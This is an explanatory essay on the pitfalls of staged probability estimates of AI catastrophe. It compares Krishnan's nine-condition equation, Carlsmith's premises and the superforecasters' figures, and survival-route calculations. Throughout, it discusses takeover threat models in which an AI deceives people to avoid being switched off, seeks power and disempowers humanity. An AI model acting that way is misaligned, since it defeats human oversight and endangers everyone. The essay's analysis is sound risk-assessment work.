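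Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had not conditioned far enough. When Silver estimated the later stages, he was probably still picturing the weak candidate he thought Trump was that summer. But a Trump who had already won four stages would have to be much stronger. Yudkowsky thinks this mistake is hard to avoid even for people who know about it, because they change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one.

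Another problem is that people prefer middling probabilities. To match the markets in March, a forecaster would have needed figures such as 80% for winning enough delegates and 90% for then surviving the convention, which would have sounded overconfident. In Krishnan's equation, a forecaster who never goes above 80% for any condition can't get a total above 13%, whatever the evidence.

Yudkowsky added that a sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. In principle, this shouldn't change the final probability. If deception has a probability of 50%, a forecaster can split it into trying to deceive and succeeding, but the two new probabilities must still multiply to 50%, for example at about 71% each. Giving each of them 50% would halve the final probability without any new evidence about AI. Yudkowsky also warned that an outcome may be reachable by other routes that skip some of the stages.

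Silver explained his failure differently. Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* that the 2% came from "subjective odds" rather than a statistical model, and Silver said there was too little history to build one, since the modern nomination process dates only from 1972. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that he conceded his early forecasts had been overconfident, but pointed out that it is hard to judge a probability from one event.

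Sam Wang of the Princeton Election Consortium blamed motivated reasoning. In *Did data journalism lose*, Wang (2016) argued that FiveThirtyEight's writers were too slow to give up their theory that Trump was doomed because they found him disagreeable. In early January Silver still put Trump's chances at only 12 or 13%. That was about twice the 6% his original figures implied with four stages to go, so he had updated, but not by enough.

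Neither Silver nor Wang blamed the multiplication. An event with a 2% chance happens one time in fifty, so Trump's nomination is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's diagnosis than the gap between 25% and 75% in March. That comparison is still partly unfair to Silver, because market prices by then reflected more than the fact that Trump had passed four stages, including how he had won and which rivals were left. The case shows how a staged forecast can go wrong, but a single case can't establish how often that happens.

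### Is correlation the main error?

One critic of staged estimates thinks people exaggerate the importance of alternative routes and underestimate how correlated the stages are. A single belief can affect several of a forecaster's answers. For instance, someone who expects technology to advance in sudden jumps may think both that AI will be hard to align with human aims and that it could take over quickly. If the early stages happen against a sceptic's expectations, the sceptic learns something about AI, and also that the people who predicted those stages may be better guides to the later ones.

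The critic looked for evidence in the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report had given for each stage. Reviewers who gave a high figure for one stage tended to give high figures for others. This is very weak evidence, as the critic admitted. There were few reviewers, the critic left one out and had to fit another's list of stages to Carlsmith's, and the correlations were not independent. The pattern might also reflect temperament, since gloomy people could give high figures for every stage even if the stages were unrelated.

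Still, this kind of disagreement matters to anyone who combines forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives all nine of Krishnan's conditions 90% and another gives them all 10%. Averaging their answers to each condition and then multiplying the averages gives 0.2%, while multiplying each forecaster's answers first and then averaging the two results gives 19.4%. These numbers match the two-worlds example because each forecaster is, in effect, describing one of the worlds. Using nine separate Metaculus questions would tend to produce the lower number, even if every forecaster answered carefully.

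### Can people do it properly?

Yudkowsky advised people never to reason this way, which is more than his argument supports. The chain rule is true, so if the conditional probabilities are correct, their product is also correct, even when it is small. A commenter under his post complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" leaves it unclear whether the fallacy is using stages or the mistakes people make with them.

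Yudkowsky's "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) was to work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) that his figures had been conditional, as he had explained in a footnote. For example, his probability that a cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not already collapsed. He had also given a low probability that running a revived person's mind on a computer would cost too much, because a world that had reached that stage would probably have very cheap computers.

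Kaufman accepted part of the criticism. He agreed that it is really hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen, and that people should therefore trust staged predictions less. His first version also included so many "other" ways to fail that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. But he denied being a motivated sceptic. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before doing the sums he had decided what probability would make him sign up.

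A commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that Kaufman could have adjusted enough. Kaufman had about 30 probabilities, and if the early steps went well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics becoming a large and successful industry, that also improved the odds at most of the later steps. Tracing such effects through 30 steps is daunting, and tracing them through nine is easier but still hard.

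Kaufman defended the method by pointing out that businesses commonly use it to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as those between seeing a product and buying it. He thinks these estimates do much better than a single guess at the overall rate. However, a business can measure what share of the people who reach each step go on to the next, so its figures are already conditional, while Krishnan had no such data. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used staged estimates "all the time". That is some evidence that skilled people can make the method work, though these forecasters learned fairly soon whether they were right, which helped them.

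The same dispute has come up again over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog split the book's argument into five stages with probabilities of 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%, which multiply to 2.6%. He said he had conditioned each stage on the earlier ones. He also argued that people can err in either direction, because they often forget to multiply at all and find long, detailed stories too believable.

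Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that a forecaster can intend to condition and still fail. Two of the stages show why this is plausible. Bentham's Bulldog gave a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make AI safe, and then a 30% chance that better methods fail too. But if ordinary training has failed, the problem is probably harder than he thought. Raising the second figure to 60% would double his total to about 5%.

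Harms also applied the method to survival. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each year of the coming century, given that it survived the year before, its chance of extinction within the century is 63%. He called this sort of reasoning nonsense, because nobody knows enough about a year like 2093 to tell 99% from 99.9%. At 99.9%, the chance of extinction is under 10%. A forecaster can therefore make either survival or catastrophe look unlikely by choosing which to divide into stages.

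Krishnan worried more about the opposite mistake, merging the factors. He wrote that this leaves people with a single event to predict, or with one large factor that has lost its meaning, such as an "intelligence" that includes acting in the world, being uncontrollable and improving itself. He is right that merging hides the reasoning. Two people who say 2% and 20% can't tell what they disagree about until they break their estimates down. But a breakdown that shows where they disagree may still give an unreliable total. A forecaster who wants both can state each factor as a conditional probability, guess the total separately, and look for the mistake if the product doesn't match the guess.

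## Are all nine conditions needed, and what do other calculations give?

Probably not all nine conditions are needed. Uniqueness, self-improvement, deception and fast development all make a catastrophe more likely, but it could happen without any one of them, so treating them as requirements makes Krishnan's total too low. Similar calculations give anything from about 1% to more than 40%. Much of that spread comes from how people divide up the question and what deadline they set.

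### Catastrophe with a condition missing

The Manifold user's complaint that a catastrophe doesn't need every condition is separate from the objection about correlation. Even if a forecaster gets every conditional probability right, their product is only the chance that all nine conditions hold. If a catastrophe can happen without one of them, its probability is higher than that product.

We can test whether a condition is needed by trying to describe a catastrophe without it, which is fairly easy for uniqueness. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine millions of AIs, each about as intelligent as a person, running much of the economy and many weapons systems. Competition between these AIs and humans could destroy humanity even though no single AI is dominant. Krishnan would answer that rival AIs hold each other back. The philosophers consider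 this too, but doubt that such a standoff would stay stable as new capabilities kept appearing. Krishnan may be right that competition helps, but his equation assigns zero probability to a catastrophe among competing AIs.

The same story works without self-improvement, since people could design and upgrade all those AIs themselves. Krishnan said only that an AI without it would "probably" be manageable, which suggests he didn't think it strictly necessary either.

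Deception (D) is supposed to keep people from switching the AI off, but by that point in the equation, Krishnan has already assumed that the AI is uncontrollable. An AI that nobody can stop doesn't need to hide anything, and one that escaped control by lying has already met the deception condition. Either way, a forecaster who conditions properly on the earlier steps should hardly lower the total for D.

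Slow development helps only if people use the extra time well. Cappelen and his co-authors argue that small risks add up over the next few thousand years. Harms's point about yearly survival figures applies here too, since nobody knows the yearly risk well enough to calculate the total, but a slow catastrophe is at least possible.

The other five conditions are harder to drop. An AI that is unintelligent, can't act in the world or can easily be stopped doesn't seem able to end humanity. The other two, agency and alien morality, are unnecessary if a person uses the AI as a weapon, and Cappelen and his co-authors count misuse by terrorists as one of the main dangers. Krishnan was asking about AI that is dangerous in its own right, so he could reasonably leave misuse out. But his total isn't comparable with estimates that include it.

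### What the extra conditions do to the total

If nine independent conditions each have a 50% probability, the probability that all of them hold is 0.2%. It rises to 1.6% if three of the conditions are unnecessary, and to 3.1% if four are.

Suppose instead that a catastrophe needs at least seven of the nine conditions, no matter which. The nine conditions can be met or not met in 512 equally likely combinations. One combination has all nine met, nine have exactly eight, and 36 have exactly seven. The chance of seven or more is therefore 46 in 512, or 9%, which is 46 times the chance of all nine.

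That rule is too loose, since it would count an AI with no intelligence and no ability to act. A more plausible rule requires the five conditions that are hard to drop and any two of the other four. This gives 2.1%, still about ten times the original figure.

Removing a condition isn't right either, because uniqueness and speed surely make some difference. A forecaster can allow for this by counting both the case where the condition holds and the case where it doesn't. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI is unique, a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is, and a 5% chance if it isn't. The total chance of catastrophe is 2% plus 4.5%, or 6.5%, of which Krishnan's equation would count only the 2%.

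### Asking how people reach safety

The Manifold user also recommended an argument by the forecaster Eli Lifland, who had reviewed Carlsmith's report. Lifland compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which players aim for positions that make winning likely. He thought people should ask how humanity could reach a state where nobody will ever release an AI that takes over, and how likely that is. In principle, asking how a catastrophe could happen gives the same answer, but he expected people who start there to picture one AI system and forget how many developers there will be.

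The risk can depend heavily on the number of developers. If each of ten has an independent 5% chance of releasing a disastrous AI, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If they all use the same methods and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 5%.

Carlsmith replied that asking about the best outcomes would bring in too many other issues, including misuse, mediocre futures and dangers unrelated to AI. But he agreed that avoiding catastrophe requires a state in which nobody releases such a system, and that his report could have said so more clearly.

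Counting routes to catastrophe can inflate the estimate, a bias that one writer on the Effective Altruism Forum has called a reverse multiple-stage fallacy. If someone lists ten separate routes and gives each a 3% chance when the true figure is 0.5%, the total comes to 30% instead of 5%. People rarely do this sum. More often they say that there are many ways for AI to go wrong and leave the listener to imagine a large number. The Manifold user's objection could be misused in this way, because the existence of other routes doesn't show that any of them is likely.

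### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's chain avoids some of these problems because it has no separate premise for uniqueness, self-improvement, deception or speed. A forecaster who thinks speed matters can raise the probability that AI disempowers humanity without ruling out a slow takeover.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions, to estimate how likely the same premises were. They first answered alone, then debated as a team and updated their answers in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). Each premise below has a deadline of 2070 and assumes the ones above it are true.

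| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do very serious damage | 65% | 25% |
| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
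| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, giving them a combined probability of 42% against his 21%. They were much more optimistic about the last three, giving them 0.5% against his 25%. They thought people would probably build dangerous AI and then stop it. Carlsmith pointed out that part of the gap is philosophical, because the last premise is that permanent human disempowerment is bad enough to count as a catastrophe.

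When the superforecasters estimated the whole chain, they gave 1%, five times the product of their median answers. Critics of staged estimates would expect a gap in this direction, but it doesn't prove a mistake, because the product of medians needn't equal the median overall estimate.

They also gave 6% on a supplemental question, which is compatible with the 1% because the two questions differ. The 1% was for "existential catastrophe by 2070 from worlds where all of 1-6 are true". The 6% was the chance that, by 2200, humanity would "either go extinct or have had its future potential drastically curtailed" through loss of control of AGI, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. The supplemental question therefore allowed 130 more years and didn't require the six premises.

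The superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, so the 6% implies an overall risk of 2.4% from AGI built by then. The later deadline and the extra routes could easily explain the remaining difference from 1%. It is harder to explain why they gave only 40% for AGI when they had given 80% for the highly capable AI in the first premise. Carlsmith noted that the definitions differ, but wondered whether they differ enough to explain the gap.

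Carlsmith lowered his confidence only a little in response, because the superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him and their record on long-range questions is less proven. By then he had raised his own total to above 10%. He had also estimated that catastrophes that didn't fit his premises might add a percentage point or two to his original 5%. Lifland gave 30% for the six premises and 35–40% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way. Both men therefore thought the six premises covered most of the risk, which would be much harder to believe of Krishnan's nine conditions.

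### Multiplying the ways to survive

Cappelen and his co-authors turn the calculation around. They list four ways in which humanity could survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

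Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The risk is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. At 10% each it is 66%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%. Someone who trusts mainly in AI's goals might give the four 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, which makes the risk 21.6%.

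Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who is 80% confident that AI will never become extremely powerful must also be more than 75% confident that humanity would survive if it did, or the risk is not below 5%. The philosophers consider that a lot of confidence, given the obstacles they find to each way of surviving.

This calculation also multiplies probabilities, and its result is higher than Krishnan's partly because it has fewer factors. The two methods tend to err in opposite directions, since Krishnan's answer is too low if he has included an unnecessary condition and the philosophers' answer is too high if they have missed a way to survive. They admit that their list may be incomplete, and adding a fifth way with a 50% chance of working would halve their 6.25% to about 3%.

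Timescale also affects the comparison between Carlsmith's original 5% and their "at least 5%", because his estimate covers only the period to 2070, while they consider thousands of years. They count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction.

### A long chain with a high total

A chain can have more conditions than Krishnan's nine and still give a high probability of doom. The podcaster Liron Shapira listed eleven claims, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that a hostile AI would spare humanity, and argued that anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of them. A blogger who debated him put probabilities on the claims and estimated the chance of doom, getting 37.5% when he did this in 2025 and 42.2% in 2026. The blogger's totals stayed high because he was willing to use extreme figures, such as a 1% chance that AI can't go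 far beyond human intelligence.

In 2025 he thought 37.5% was far too high. He multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were much less worried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials didn't seem alarmed. The result was 3.38%. The three discounts multiply to 0.09, so his final answer could not have exceeded 9% even if the chain had made doom certain. He also called them Bayes factors, which should multiply odds instead of probabilities. Applied to the odds, they would have given about 5%.

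In 2026 Krishnan dropped two of the discounts and took a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.88% and 40% on his own 42.2%. That gave 17.42%. Keeping the old discounts would have given 3.8%, so nearly all of the increase came from the change of method. The new method isn't clearly better, because the 0.88% was for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which isn't the outcome his chain describes, and he admitted the 60% weight was largely arbitrary.

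He had stronger reasons for trusting superforecasters less. They had given only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. But some of the year's evidence made him less gloomy. He raised the chance that people would catch and stop a misaligned AI from 20% to 30%, because people had paid attention to several alarming but limited incidents.

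### Ranges instead of single figures

A health economist has argued that these calculations go wrong by using a single number for each step. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts, to estimate the probability of steps like Carlsmith's, but without the 2070 deadline. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

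The method came from work on Drake's equation by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. An average can be high even when there is a large chance of zero. For example, if the galaxy is equally likely to have a million civilisations besides our own or none, the average is half a million, but finding no others would not be surprising.

In the AI version, about half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. One low answer is enough to make a product small, however high the others are. The economist summarised the results with a geometric mean of the odds, which came to 1.6%. The ordinary average, which gives very small probabilities much less influence, was about 9.6%.

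Critics objected to the 1.6%, and for betting or planning they were right. Suppose a player wins only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or 98% of the time. The chance of winning is then either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. A player who believed the 9% would turn down a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, even though it makes $5 on average.

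The comparison with Drake's equation also fails here. The number of civilisations can be anything from one to millions, so its average is different from the chance of zero. An AI catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so the ordinary average of its possible probabilities is its probability.

Mixing different people's answers also removed any correlation between the answers. When the economist kept each person's answers together, the ordinary average rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. He accepted that correlation was the main weakness of his approach.

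The ranges are still useful because they show that a group's average can be near 10% even when few of its members would give that answer. They measure disagreement among 42 survey respondents, not the behaviour of AI, so they can't show which respondents are right.

### Describing uncertainty without probabilities

Krishnan thought uncertainty about AI was too deep to put odds on. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) offers a way to use numbers while still taking that uncertainty seriously. (P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants experts to separate randomness from ignorance.

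Lohn uses the example of a die with only three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. One side in six is known to have a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which he calls Belief. Two sides are known to be blank, so as many as four could have stars, and he calls this 4/6 the Plausibility. The gap between the two figures is ignorance, and it would disappear if someone turned the die over. Someone who considered only the visible sides might instead say the probability of rolling a star is one in three.

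The same probability can therefore describe very different states of knowledge. One expert who says 25% may have evidence that adds up to 25% for catastrophe and 75% against. Another may have 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability from only the evidence for and against, so both get 25%. But the first expert thinks catastrophe is fairly implausible, while the second can hardly rule anything out. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

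Lohn thinks this could clear up some disagreements. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. He points out that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe and differ only in how much evidence they see against it. Nobody asked the groups about this, so it is only a possibility. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that the disagreement was also partly about timing. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI and the worried group gave 40%, although severe harm is broader than existential catastrophe.

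Lohn's approach would give each condition in the Strange Equation two figures, a Belief and a Plausibility. Suppose these are 30% and 80% for every condition, and the evidence on each is independent. The Belief that all nine conditions hold is then 0.002%, and the Plausibility is 13%. Krishnan's single answer would fall somewhere between the two, and where it fell would depend mostly on how he filled in what he didn't know.

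Lohn admits that the method has problems of its own. Experts would still be putting numbers on things they can't measure, and they have had less practice with these numbers than with probabilities. Different rules for combining the experts' numbers can also give different results. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and each assigns the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If each instead assigns the rest to certainty that there will be no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule.

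Lohn mainly aims to communicate risk better and doesn't promise more accurate forecasts. A government told that the risk is between 0.002% and 13% would learn how little the experts know, but would still have to decide how much to spend on prevention.
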